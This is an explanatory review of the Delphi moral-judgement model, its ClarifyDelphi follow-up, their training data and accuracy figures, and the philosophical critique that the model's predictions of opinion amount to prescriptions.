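# ClarifyDelphi and the 2025 Delphi Article: How Chandra Bhagavatula and Co-authors Developed Delphi after Its Critics

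## The original Delphi and the objections to it

Delphi is a language model that predicts how people would judge everyday actions. It returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released it in October 2021 with a website where anyone could type in a question. Chandra Bhagavatula, then at the Allen Institute, was one of the ten authors.

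The model belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies whether and how computers can take account of moral considerations. Much earlier work in the field was top-down, meaning that researchers chose a few principles and tried to make a machine apply them. Delphi is bottom-up and learned from a very large number of examples that people had already judged. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi*, gave a practical reason for this choice. "Thou shalt not kill" is easy to state, but no short list of rules covers all its exceptions, such as self-defence and killing mosquitoes. They called their aim descriptive because the model was meant to report what people believe is right, without making a claim about what is right.

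Critics attacked that description within weeks. Two later works by overlapping teams, both including Bhagavatula, took Delphi further. ClarifyDelphi (2023) is a system that asks a question whose answer could change the judgement. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, is the revised study of Delphi itself.

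### What Delphi takes in and returns

Delphi has two main modes. In free-form mode, the user describes a situation as a phrase or question, and the model returns a class label (positive, negative or "discretionary", meaning the choice is up to the person) and a short written verdict. For "driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license", the verdict is "it is irresponsible". In yes/no mode, the user enters a statement that makes a moral claim, and the model returns agreement or disagreement. For "women cannot be scientists", it returns "no, women can". The 2021 version had a third mode, which picked the more acceptable of two actions, but the authors later set it aside as outside Delphi's intended use.

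The 2021 model's label and written verdict can contradict each other. For "stealing money if you are bored", it gave a negative label but the words "it's okay". It answers questions without an intermediate reasoning step that a user could inspect.

Jiang and colleagues stressed above all that Delphi's output changes with context. Ignoring a phone call is "rude", but ignoring one from an unknown number is "okay". Ignoring the boss's call during working hours is "wrong", unless the person is in a meeting. Philosophers call such judgements defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but further facts can strengthen, weaken or reverse them. To measure this ability, the team wrote 259 situations by hand, starting from simple actions and adding circumstances. Delphi got 88.7% of them right. GPT-3, the general-purpose model that OpenAI had released in 2020, got 72.6% after seeing thirty worked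 examples and 75.4% after seeing three. The journal article reports Delphi's lead over the weaker of these two settings, 16.1 points; its lead over the stronger one is 13.3 points.

### Training

The team built Delphi in three stages. They began with T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that turns one piece of text into another. Next came UNICORN, a version of T5-11B that Allen Institute researchers had trained further on six sets of common-sense questions. The team reasoned that moral judgements often depend on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin first requires knowing about electricity. Finally, the team trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank (Norm Bank), a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. Four passes through the data took about 72 hours on Google's specialised chips.

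The middle stage mattered little. When the team skipped UNICORN and trained T5-11B directly on Norm Bank, accuracy at telling bad actions from acceptable ones fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Nearly all of the moral training came from Norm Bank. In a trial with a smaller T5 model, a thousandth of the training data (about 1,400 examples) was enough for 86.9% accuracy, against 93.2% with the full set. The variety of examples also mattered more than their number, since a mixed sample with 1% of the data gave better results than a set seven times as large that held only actions without circumstances, such as "speaking".

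### Norm Bank and the people behind it

Norm Bank is a compilation. The team converted five existing datasets into a common question-and-answer format and kept the judgements as they found them.

| Source | Examples | Where the judgement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | about 1.45 million | Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about situations from Reddit forums, the *Dear Abby* advice column and a collection of short stories |
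| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Crowdworkers wrote a moral and an immoral action to go with a given norm |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Annotators marked online posts as offensive or harmless |
| Scruples | 28,000 | Annotators chose the less ethical of two actions (used only for the comparison mode) |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios, mostly from crowdworkers, chosen because the right answer was not in dispute |

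Social Chemistry thus supplies almost nine tenths of the whole. The total is also larger than the number of independent judgements, because the team turned each of Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb into about five examples on average. They did this by adding background, rephrasing statements as questions and varying the grammar. For the yes/no mode they also reversed rules: "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the correct reply.

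The judges were paid crowdworkers, whom the journal article describes as primarily educated, white and American. The team had no direct access to them and relied on what the makers of the original datasets had reported. A month after Delphi's release, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) wrote in their critique *A Word on Machine Ethics* that three of the five datasets draw wholly or largely on a single Reddit forum, *Am I the Asshole?*, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong.

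### How accurate it was

The abstract of the 2021 preprint compares an accuracy of 92.1% for Delphi with 52.3% for GPT-3, but the two figures measure different things. Delphi's figure is the share of its free-form verdicts that at least two of three crowdworkers found plausible, while GPT-3's is the share of class labels it got right without being shown any examples. When the team showed GPT-3 thirty examples and had crowdworkers judge its verdicts in the same way, it scored 83.9%, about eight points below Delphi.

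The journal article repeats the exercise with newer models. Delphi scores 92.8%, GPT-3.5 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%. The two newer models were given no examples, while GPT-3 scored 82.8% with thirty, higher than either of them. Some of Delphi's advantage may therefore come from familiarity with how Norm Bank's annotators grade and phrase things, so the whole gap may not reflect a better grasp of people's moral views.

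Before the website opened to everyone, the team prepared a harder test that was closer to how the public would soon use Delphi. They gathered 2,160 tricky questions from the site's early logs and from crowdworkers, who were asked what they would want to ask an AI system. On these questions, raters' acceptance of Delphi's verdicts fell to 80.6%, compared with 75.8% for GPT-3. The team therefore knew that Delphi would get about one in five such questions wrong.

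### The public demo

The website, Ask Delphi, accepted any text. It was meant to show what the model could do and to collect feedback, so visitors could mark whether they agreed with each answer.

Some of Delphi's answers drew ridicule and others alarm. The 2021 preprint already listed a few comic ones, such as that stealing a base in baseball was "wrong" and running a blender at three in the afternoon was "rude". Visitors to the site found worse answers. Delphi's developers later acknowledged that it had mishandled queries including "black people walking towards you at night" and "mass genocide for greater good". *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *Wired* covered the project that autumn, and the journal article cites all three where it concedes that Delphi has "pervasive biases". By November, Talat and colleagues treated the offensive answers as well documented and declined to reprint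 any.

Near the end of the original paper, Jiang and colleagues warned that neither the model nor the demo was intended to give people moral advice. By November 2021 the website also carried a notice: "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." The team later used about 78,000 of the queries to retrain the model.

### Four publications and Bhagavatula's part in them

The first preprint, *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*, dates from October 2021. It already included a test for social bias based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a test of how well Delphi adapts to particular ethical theories, so neither test was a response to the critics.

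In July 2022 a revision retitled *Can Machines Learn Morality? The Delphi Experiment* replaced the 2021 preprint. It has a section on counterarguments and adds the 259 hand-written situations, trials of Delphi as a detector of hate speech and as a guide for story-writing software, and Delphi+, the version retrained on queries from the demo. The philosophical framing also changed. The preprint had appealed to descriptive and situational ethics, while the revision presents Delphi as a large-scale form of the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 procedure of collecting many people's judgements of particular cases and looking for patterns in them. The journal article calls Delphi "grounded" in Rawls's framework, which makes it sound as if this framing had been there from the start.

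ClarifyDelphi followed as a preprint in December 2022 and appeared in July 2023 at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. The team submitted the journal article in December 2023. The journal accepted it a year later and published it in 2025. The article's comparison with GPT-4 must be new, because OpenAI didn't release that model until March 2023. Delphi-Hybrid, which combines Delphi's predictions with hand-written moral rules, also appears to be new.

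Bhagavatula's work on the project began before Delphi existed. He is a co-author of UNICORN and the first author of one of the six question sets used to build it. According to the contribution notes in the journal article, he and Ronan Le Bras built the initial prototypes and ran the proof-of-concept experiments. He also built the back end of the demo, advised on the experiments with other applications, and was one of nine people who wrote the paper. He is the last author of ClarifyDelphi, a position that usually goes to a project's senior researcher in this field. By the time of the journal article, he was affiliated with a company, ChipStack AI. The contribution notes list only tasks, and the claims in these papers belong to all their authors jointly.

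### The objections

Talat and colleagues published their critique as a preprint in November 2021, and a later version appeared in 2022 at NAACL, another computational linguistics conference. Five of their objections bear on everything the Delphi team did afterwards:

- Delphi works from a snippet of text with no surrounding situation, although context can change what people think is right.
- A model that hands out moral judgements sets norms whatever its builders intend, so description turns into prescription.
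- Averaging many people's opinions treats the usual view as the correct one, and usual views have often been unjust.
- The annotators were mostly white and North American, and nobody had shown that their moral views were diverse.
- Nobody answers for Delphi's verdicts, because a model is not an agent and the crowdworkers have no control over what it does with their judgements.

The critics thought these objections would apply even to a more accurate Delphi. They compared machine learning systems to seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics, and argued that engineers can build in safety directly and leave moral reasoning to humans. In their view, training a morality model on crowdsourced data without an ethical framework rests on a category error.

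They also complained that the preprint was written almost exclusively from the standpoint of computer science. The team did change on this point, growing from ten authors to eighteen by the time of the journal article, including Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, and Sydney Levine, who contributed expertise in moral psychology.

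## How ClarifyDelphi asks for the missing context

Delphi works only from the words a user types. Given "stealing money if you are bored", it has no information about who took the money, from whom, or what happened afterwards. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, the conference version of their critique, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected that this amounts to judging "in a vacuum". They also argued, as their first version had not, that nobody may be able to determine in advance what kinds of context a moral decision requires.

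In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2023) cite the critique and respond with a system that takes the same sort of short description as Delphi and returns a question. For "lying to a friend", it might ask why the user lied. The user's answer becomes part of the description, and Delphi judges the longer version. Delphi could not ask for context itself, though it could already use context that people volunteered. Jiang and colleagues report that it called killing a bear wrong but killing one to save a child okay.

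### Strengtheners and weakeners

The method relies on everyday moral judgements being defeasible, which means that further facts can reinforce or overturn them. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is generally kind. The fact that the other person is a colleague supports this default judgement and is called a strengthener, while the fact that the other person is a toddler counts against it and is called a weakener.

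A weakener can make an action look better. Most people would call "I took the car from my neighbor" wrong. In the team's instructions for its raters, the weakener is that the speaker asked the neighbor first, because this makes the action acceptable, and the strengthener is that the speaker trashed the car.

Pyatkin and colleagues' central claim is that the most informative question is the one whose possible answers would lead to the most different judgements. By this standard, "Who is the coffee for?" is a much better question than "What colour is the cup?", whose answer would be new information but would probably not change the judgement.

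### Learning to ask from people

The team first needed examples of good questions, so it had five crowdworkers write a question about each of 6,425 short situations, which gave about 32,000 questions. The workers had to imagine that a friend or colleague had come to them for advice. The most important requirement, according to the instructions, was to ask something whose answer might change their judgement. For "I married my sister's friend", the example question was "What does your sister think about this?" Workers could also tick a box if a question was very hard to think of. The instructions gave "trying to poison your child" as a case where no answer would help.

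The team then trained T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to produce such questions from a situation. Training on more than about 5,000 situations improved the questions very little. The kind of question in the training data mattered more. When the researchers trained the model on a reading-comprehension dataset instead, its questions were the least informative of all, because the questions in that dataset are about information already in the text.

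A model trained this way imitates the questions people write, but only the next stage of training measures whether the answers would matter.

### Scoring a question by its possible answers

During training, ClarifyDelphi scores each question in four steps:

1. A second T5-large model writes two hypothetical answers to the question, one meant as a weakener and one as a strengthener.
2. A fusion step merges each answer with the original situation, so that "stealing money from your parents" might become "stealing money from your parents by stealing it from their wallet".
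3. Delphi reads both merged descriptions and gives each a probability of being bad, ok or good.
4. The question earns a reward equal to the distance between these two sets of probabilities.

The team trained the answer-writing model on about 77,000 examples from a companion dataset and about 4,000 that they obtained by prompting GPT-3 for a "good" and a "bad" answer. For instance, if the situation is learning to take a joke and the question is what the joke was, the good answer could be that friends were teasing each other and the bad one that the joke was offensive. The team used Delphi to decide which of GPT-3's answers was the weakener. Another off-the-shelf model filtered out answers that contradicted the situation or just repeated it.

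The distance in the last step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To compute it for distributions P and Q, one first takes their average, M. One then measures how far each distribution lies from M and averages the two results:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × ln(P/M) over the three classes. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when they do not overlap.

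Invented numbers for the coffee example show how the reward behaves. Suppose the question is "Who is the coffee for?" If the answer is the toddler, Delphi gives probabilities of 0.80 for bad, 0.15 for ok and 0.05 for good. If it is the colleague, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The average is (0.45, 0.225, 0.325). The two distributions diverge from this average by 0.306 and 0.304 nats, so the reward is about 0.30. If the question is instead "What colour is the cup?", a red cup gives (0.10, 0.30, 0.60) and a blue one (0.12, 0.30, 0.58), so the reward is only about 0.0005.

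The reward doesn't require the verdict to flip, so even a well-rewarded question may leave it unchanged. For example, a question still earns some reward if both answers leave an action "bad", one with a probability of 0.55 and the other with 0.95. This fits the definition of defeasibility, which covers strengthening a judgment as well as reversing it.

The team trained the question generator on this reward using proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method. The algorithm compares each question's score with the score a separate value model predicted, then makes the question more likely if it scored higher than predicted and less likely if it scored lower. It also limits how much each update can gain by changing a question's probability, which keeps training stable. Training took 6,000 steps and about two days on four graphics cards. It needed no further human data because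 the models that computed the reward already existed.

Once training is over, the answer-writing model drops out. The finished system needs only a situation, and a real user supplies the answer.

### What the experiments found

The main test used 500 situations. Raters first checked whether each question was grammatical, relevant and informative, and at least 448 of each system's 500 questions passed. In the second round, raters judged whether the situation was generally okay or not okay, then said whether they could think of an answer to the question that would change their mind and one that would make them more certain. The team also ran an automatic test that counted how often hypothetical answers flipped Delphi's judgement.

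| System | Raters could think of both kinds of answer | ... of an answer that would change their mind | ... of an answer that would make them surer | Answers that flipped Delphi's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Always asks "why" | 37% | 41% | 60% | 22% |
| Generate-and-rank pipeline | 35% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Same generator without reinforcement learning | 34% | 37% | 54% | 21% |

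Reinforcement learning therefore raised the share of questions with both kinds of answer by ten percentage points. The advantage over always asking "why" was smaller, at seven points. Always asking "why" did well for such a crude strategy, and Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign that motives and reasons are important in moral reasoning. For more than half of ClarifyDelphi's questions, raters could think of no answer that would change their mind. The poisoning example suggests that some situations may not allow one.

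In the automatic test, however, the pipeline did best. It generates several candidate questions, has the answer-writing model answer each one, and keeps the question with the largest divergence between Delphi's judgements. Answers to its questions flipped Delphi's judgement 33% of the time, against 25% for ClarifyDelphi, and its average divergence was also higher (0.259 against 0.191). But raters found both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions.

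Pyatkin and colleagues say the mismatch arises because Delphi's probabilities are not always well calibrated, meaning that they don't reliably match how likely its judgements are to be right. They warn that relying too heavily on a model's output can pass on its errors. The pipeline also had an advantage on the automatic test, because it chose its questions by the same quantity the test uses. The human scores show that selecting harder for that quantity doesn't reliably produce better questions. Some optimisation against Delphi helped, since ClarifyDelphi beat the version without reinforcement learning on every measure, but the reward only roughly reflects what people find relevant.

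ClarifyDelphi's questions vary in quality. Many ask for a detail missing from the description, such as "What kind of pests?" for exterminating pests on one's property. The "why" questions mostly concern the motives of the person acting. More rarely, the system asks how the other person sees the matter, as in "What is the friend's opinion of your attire?" This is a notable gap for a moral adviser, since the crowdworkers' model question about marrying a sister's friend asked for this kind of information. Other questions miss the point. For "agreeing to go out with someone who bullied you", ClarifyDelphi asked "Why are they bullying you?", and for "being careful when opening your car door in a parking lot", it asked "Are you aware of what is inside your car?"

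### How far this meets the objection

ClarifyDelphi changes the situation that Talat and colleagues described, because a user no longer has to guess which facts Delphi needs, and the verdict can change as the user supplies them. But ClarifyDelphi learned which facts matter largely from Delphi. Delphi sorted some of the training answers into weakeners and strengtheners and supplied the probabilities used to calculate every reward. It also gives the final verdict. The version of Delphi used in training was small, built on T5-large, with about a fourteenth of the parameters of the 11-billion-parameter model.

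This dependence matters most where Delphi is wrong. If Delphi had never learned that coffee is bad for toddlers, its probabilities would barely differ between the toddler and the colleague, and "Who is the coffee for?" would receive almost no reward. Reinforcement learning would then steer the generator away from the question a sensible person would ask first. Similarly, if Delphi's judgement shifts with a person's nationality when it should not, the generator is rewarded for asking about nationality. The crowdsourced questions provide some protection, because the generator starts from what people chose to ask, but the reward can't correct Delphi's own errors. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and leave better ways of detecting diverging answers to future work.

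The human evaluation also doesn't show whether ClarifyDelphi's questions lead to better verdicts. Raters said whether they could think of an answer that would shift their own judgment, but they did not judge whether Delphi's verdict then shifted in the same direction. A direct test would ask people to judge situations that include real answers to the questions, then check whether Delphi agrees with those people more often after clarification than before. The paper reports no such test, though it does show that ClarifyDelphi asks better questions than its rivals.

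The team stops ClarifyDelphi's dialogue after three turns because the merged descriptions then start to deteriorate and the questions become repetitive. The authors find that the first two questions generally capture the most important missing facts. That may be true of "daydreaming sometimes", but one sentence with three additions cannot describe a quarrel with a long history. The authors also say that what counts as relevant context reflects Western views, because the team restricted its annotation tasks to workers in the United States.

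No question can resolve part of the original objection, because Talat and colleagues meant more by context than missing facts. They cited a 2016 study by Kathryn Francis and colleagues, in which people chose differently when they met a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read it as text. Participants had the facts in both cases, but their relation to those facts differed. ClarifyDelphi can learn that the other person is a toddler, but it receives that fact as a few more words. It therefore addresses the objection that the description is too short, but not the objection that reading a description differs from being in the situation.

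### Later research on models that ask

People now ask general-purpose chatbots many of the questions they once typed into Ask Delphi, and researchers have begun to test whether these systems can identify missing information. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) call ClarifyDelphi a "notable exception" in a field where researchers mostly test verdicts. They asked six language models and a group of lay people to assess moral scenarios and, among other tasks, to name any further information relevant to the judgement. Nearly 600 raters then compared the responses in pairs.

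With twelve scenarios from published datasets, four of the six models did better than lay people at naming missing information. The margins were small, and even the best model, DeepSeek V3, would win only about 55% of its pairings with the human responses. In a second experiment, the team wrote twelve new scenarios that mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than lay people at naming missing information in these, and three models were worse at picking out the relevant facts in the scenarios. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay group on any task. The human responses were the best of several for each scenario, so the models were compared with better answers than the average person would give. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

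These models were explicitly told to look for gaps. Without that instruction, they may recognise a gap and answer anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested this on ambiguous queries in general, not specifically moral ones. Models could often identify a query as ambiguous when asked, but they rarely responded with a clarifying question. Retrieved background text made them even less likely to ask one, whether or not the query was ambiguous. The paper points to training as a likely cause, because human raters reward responses that look helpful. ClarifyDelphi avoids this problem because it only asks questions, but that also means it cannot decide that a description is already sufficient.

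Much of Delphi's training material came from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?*, where commenters can vote "INFO" if they need more information before they can judge. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four chatbots the same option in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a study of 2,939 dilemmas from the forum. When the chatbots had to pick a label, they chose INFO too rarely for the researchers to include it as a category in their follow-up sample.

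The same study shows why an answer from the user can't be treated as a neutral fact. Retelling a dilemma from a different point of view, with the underlying conflict unchanged, flipped 24.3% of verdicts, while minor edits flipped 7.5%. Adding a single sentence also shifted verdicts: narrators who admitted they had reacted this way before received more blame, and those who insisted they had done nothing wrong often did too. ClarifyDelphi puts its questions to the person who wants the verdict. Its fusion step also changes the wording of the description along with the facts, so some of the flips in its automatic test could come from phrasing.

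ClarifyDelphi asks questions so that Delphi can give a verdict. OpenAI has also taken up the idea of asking first, but to help users think through a decision. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced a change in how ChatGPT should handle high-stakes personal decisions. If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer.

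## Whether Delphi predicts moral judgements or makes them

ClarifyDelphi can collect more facts before Delphi answers, but the answer is still a verdict such as "it's rude". Delphi's developers regard that verdict as a prediction of what people would say, while Talat and colleagues regard it as a moral judgement in its own right. If the developers are right, Delphi resembles an opinion poll, which can be accurate or inaccurate and which nobody has to obey. Greater accuracy does not help if the critics are right, because nobody has justified using a model to tell people what to do.

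### The argument from verdicts

Both versions of the critique make the same argument:

1. To make a moral judgement is to state how an action or a state of the world ought to be, which is a prescription.
2. Delphi produces moral judgements, including judgements of cases that no annotator ever saw.
3. Delphi therefore prescribes, whatever its makers intend.

Talat and colleagues accept that a collection of judgements might help researchers describe a population's ethics, provided the researchers justify using it over surveys and behavioural experiments. They object to going from collecting judgements to generating them. "Descriptive models do not require textbooks, and do not make decisions", they write, whereas the Delphi team called Norm Bank a moral textbook for machines. The first version of their paper adds that the Delphi team had highlighted some outputs as approximately correct, including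 the advice not to drink coffee during pregnancy, although doctors disagree about moderate amounts. A forecast of opinion is correct if people hold that opinion, but here the team seemed to be vouching for the advice itself.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Delphi's outputs are worded like moral judgements, but this doesn't show that Delphi makes such judgements, since a guidebook author can write "it is rude to refuse tea" while thinking the custom silly. Delphi's ability to respond to unseen cases doesn't show it either, because election forecasters also estimate votes that nobody has yet cast.

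In the July 2022 revision of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues defend roughly this reading. They point out that "normative" means "prescriptive" in philosophy, while social scientists use it for whatever most people do. Smoking indoors was once normative in the social scientists' sense, but that did not make it right. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers without endorsing them.

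The comparison fits Delphi's purpose but not its output. A survey report names the population and gives the share who chose each answer. Delphi prints "it's rude", and the reader has to add "according to most American crowdworkers". The revision acknowledges that people tend to read intentions into generated text and that some may treat Delphi as a moral authority. It also cites evidence that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others avoid it. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' assurance that one can report common moral beliefs without influencing anyone's.

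Delphi is not comparable to a poll when another program acts on its output. In one of the team's experiments, Delphi ranked candidate sentences for a story-writing model, and the system kept the most morally positive ones. Jiang and colleagues report in the journal article that these stories scored 12.1% to 30.5% higher for prosocial content than those from the strongest alternatives. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. In such systems, a prediction about opinion determines what the program does, so the critics' conclusion holds for these uses, even if it does not hold for a researcher who uses Delphi to study American opinion.

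### What averaging can and cannot do

Talat and colleagues argue that averaging opinions does not suit morality. They contrast it with a contest the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the truth. Anyone can check an ox's weight, but the average moral opinion is often just the prevailing one. They cite prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. They call a moral system derived from existing opinions "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives people no chance to argue with the result.

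In the 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues use almost the same example to suggest the opposite. A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, could compare averaging judgements to averaging guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. Jiang and colleagues do not endorse realism, and they say that someone who thinks humans construct morality could also find a use for the data. But the marble comparison works only if people's mistakes are largely independent. Suppose each person's error consists of a bias *b* that everyone shares and an individual error with a typical size of σ. The average of *n* people is then off by *b*, plus or minus about σ/√*n*, so a bigger crowd reduces only the individual error. Jiang and colleagues warn that crowdworkers have shared prejudices. Where crowdworkers share a prejudice, more data would make Delphi a better predictor of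 opinion without bringing it closer to a moral truth.

Averaging also hides disagreement. The critics note that a well-trained model of Delphi's type should at best reproduce the spread of answers found in a poll of its annotators. Delphi gives only one verdict, so a question that splits people 55 to 45 can look the same as one that splits them 99 to 1. This is a fault even by the authors' descriptive standard, and the revision lists reporting a range of opinions as future work. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) takes that approach with dilemmas from *Am I the Asshole?*. Its dataset keeps each commenter's judgement, not only the majority's, and scores each dilemma from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for complete agreement. Researchers can then test whether a model reproduces the disagreement as well as the majority verdict.

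Talat and colleagues also see a dilemma in the Delphi team's praise for diverse judgements, because conflicting judgements are expected in a description of opinion but are contradictions in a moral code. In their revision, the Delphi team call this argument "philosophically mistaken", because philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. That is a good defence of starting from conflicting data, but Delphi has no step that reconciles them. It labels practising drums at 12:15 "okay" and at 12:30 "rude". It labels torturing a cat in secret "cruel", yet doing it "if others don't see it" is "okay". These lapses may come more from the language model than from disagreement among annotators. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which examined Delphi with psychological instruments to find out whose moral views it expresses, expected averaging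 to cause inconsistencies too.

### Whose opinions, and who answers for them

The 2021 preprint used the word "diverse" sixteen times. Talat and colleagues asked whether it referred to the annotators' moral views, their backgrounds or the range of topics, and found no adequate evidence for any of these. They added that varied backgrounds would not guarantee varied moral views, and that the Delphi team had not reported asking annotators about their moral attitudes.

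The revision answers that no dataset can represent every viewpoint. Even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. This is true, but it doesn't explain why Delphi should represent these particular annotators. The journal article gives a better answer by claiming only that Delphi predicts "the moral judgements of US participants". But the team didn't record the age or gender of the crowdworkers who rated Delphi's verdicts, so Delphi's best-known accuracy figure measures agreement with people readers know very little about.

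The team has said less about the objection that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. The critics point out that European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, and doubt that anyone could contest a moral prediction made inside a larger system. The revision says that humans should decide whether and how to apply Delphi, and supports regulation against misuse. The journal article describes a request form that restricts Norm Bank to research. These measures may limit harmful uses, but neither paper identifies who would be accountable for a verdict that hurt someone.

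### Rawls as a foundation

The revision and the journal article both present Delphi as a large-scale version of a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951 but never carried out. Collecting people's judgements and looking for patterns was only the first half of the procedure. A philosopher would then state the patterns as general principles, which Rawls called "explications", and extend them to new cases.

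Delphi departs from Rawls's procedure in two respects. Rawls wanted principles that people could read and dispute, whereas Delphi's 11 billion numerical parameters encode whatever patterns it finds. In his 1951 paper, Rawls also counted only the considered judgements of competent people, meaning those who are informed, reasonable and able to sympathise with the interests at stake. Norm Bank has no such filter. In the journal article, Bhagavatula and co-authors mention doubts about the competence of the judges in similar studies, but reply that other research supports the reliability of bottom-up methods for describing moral judgement.

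Citing Rawls also makes it harder to claim that Delphi only describes moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the revision that Rawls thought a bottom-up method could lead to prescriptive conclusions. They say that reaching such conclusions would need further arguments, which they do not offer. If Delphi takes only the collection of judgements from Rawls, citing him gives its verdicts no moral authority, but if it adopts his whole procedure, it is a normative project, as the critics said.

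### What changed in the journal article

The journal article is more careful than its predecessors about whose judgements Delphi predicts, but it still calls Norm Bank a "moral textbook" and describes the other models' low scores as a limited "moral sense". It also softens the warning about use. The revision said that Delphi "should not be used as an independent moral authority". The article says that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide", and leaves it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor might give ethical advice. "Not ready" suggests a problem that engineers could fix, whereas Talat and colleagues had called such models "unsafe at any accuracy" because they objected to the role itself.

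The 2025 Delphi article cites the critique by Talat and colleagues only once, as the source for a sentence about people who stress "the individual and personal nature of morality" and therefore consider it futile to give machines moral values. Talat and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that ethics is a public process in which societies revise their norms through debate and dissent, and that automated verdicts cut that process short.

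Because the article misstates the objection, its reply mostly fails to address it. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that societies share many moral rules, including research on homicide law and on cooperation in 60 societies. This evidence is relevant to one of the critics' lesser points, that one population's judgements may not transfer to another. But it doesn't answer their main point, because a society can agree on something and be wrong, as many were about slavery.

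### How well Delphi predicts

If Delphi is a forecasting tool, its accuracy is the main evidence in its favour. The journal article says that Delphi's predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers 92.8% of the time". The results in the 2022 revision show that this figure is instead the average of two scores, 91.2% in free-form mode and 94.3% in yes/no mode, from crowdworkers who rated whether Delphi's written verdicts were plausible. That is an easier test than matching a label, because several different verdicts on the same action can be plausible.

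| Measure (%) | Delphi | GPT-3, thirty examples | GPT-3, no examples | Always choosing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Free-form: bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Free-form: verdict plausible to raters | 91.2 | 83.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Yes/no: agree or disagree | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
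| Yes/no: verdict plausible to raters | 94.3 | 81.6 | not tested | not tested |

On the strictest measure, a choice among three labels, Delphi is right 80.4% of the time. About two thirds of its errors confuse "good" with "discretionary", a boundary the team itself considers unclear. These errors disappear when the team merges the two labels. Delphi's near-perfect score in yes/no mode is less meaningful than it seems, because the team made many of the statements by mechanically reversing others.

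The article's 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples is the average of two classification scores, 52.3% and 68.1%, so it does not measure the same thing as Delphi's 92.8%, which comes from human ratings. On those ratings, GPT-3 averaged 75.2% with three examples and 82.8% with thirty. The article's introduction gives the rival models' range as 60.2% to 79.5%, which omits the 82.8% reported later. The 79.5% is GPT-4's score without examples, and the main text does not name the measure used. GPT-3 gained almost eight points from the extra examples, which suggests that GPT-4 would have done better with some too. Delphi leads its closest reported rival by ten points, and all of these rivals are now old.

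The 259 hand-written situations, on which Delphi also beat GPT-3, test more directly whether it adjusts to context. The journal article reports that when the team changed a situation, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change matched in 74.5% of cases. However, the team chose the situations, and the revision describes details that misled Delphi. Its verdict on killing a bear correctly stayed the same when the bear was described as cute, but changed when the bear was described as ugly.

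Delphi's cultural errors raise the separate problem of how to tell when a prediction is wrong. Delphi calls kissing someone on the cheek in greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but wrongly accepts it in Qatar. It also calls eating with the left hand in India "normal", which the authors count as a mistake because many people there consider it unclean. But American crowdworkers might well call it normal too, in which case Delphi has correctly predicted the judgement of its stated population. The answer is a mistake only if Delphi is supposed to know Indian customs, and the authors' own description of Delphi does not include that standard.

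### Tests of newer models

General-purpose models now predict everyday norms well without training on a special moral textbook. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 how socially appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 scenarios. Its answers explained 89% of the variation in average human ratings. The study also found that models predicted the average more accurately than individual people did. This weakens the journal article's claim that AI systems need explicit moral teaching to predict human judgement. The study is also a clear example of a descriptive task, because the target is the average rating of a particular group.

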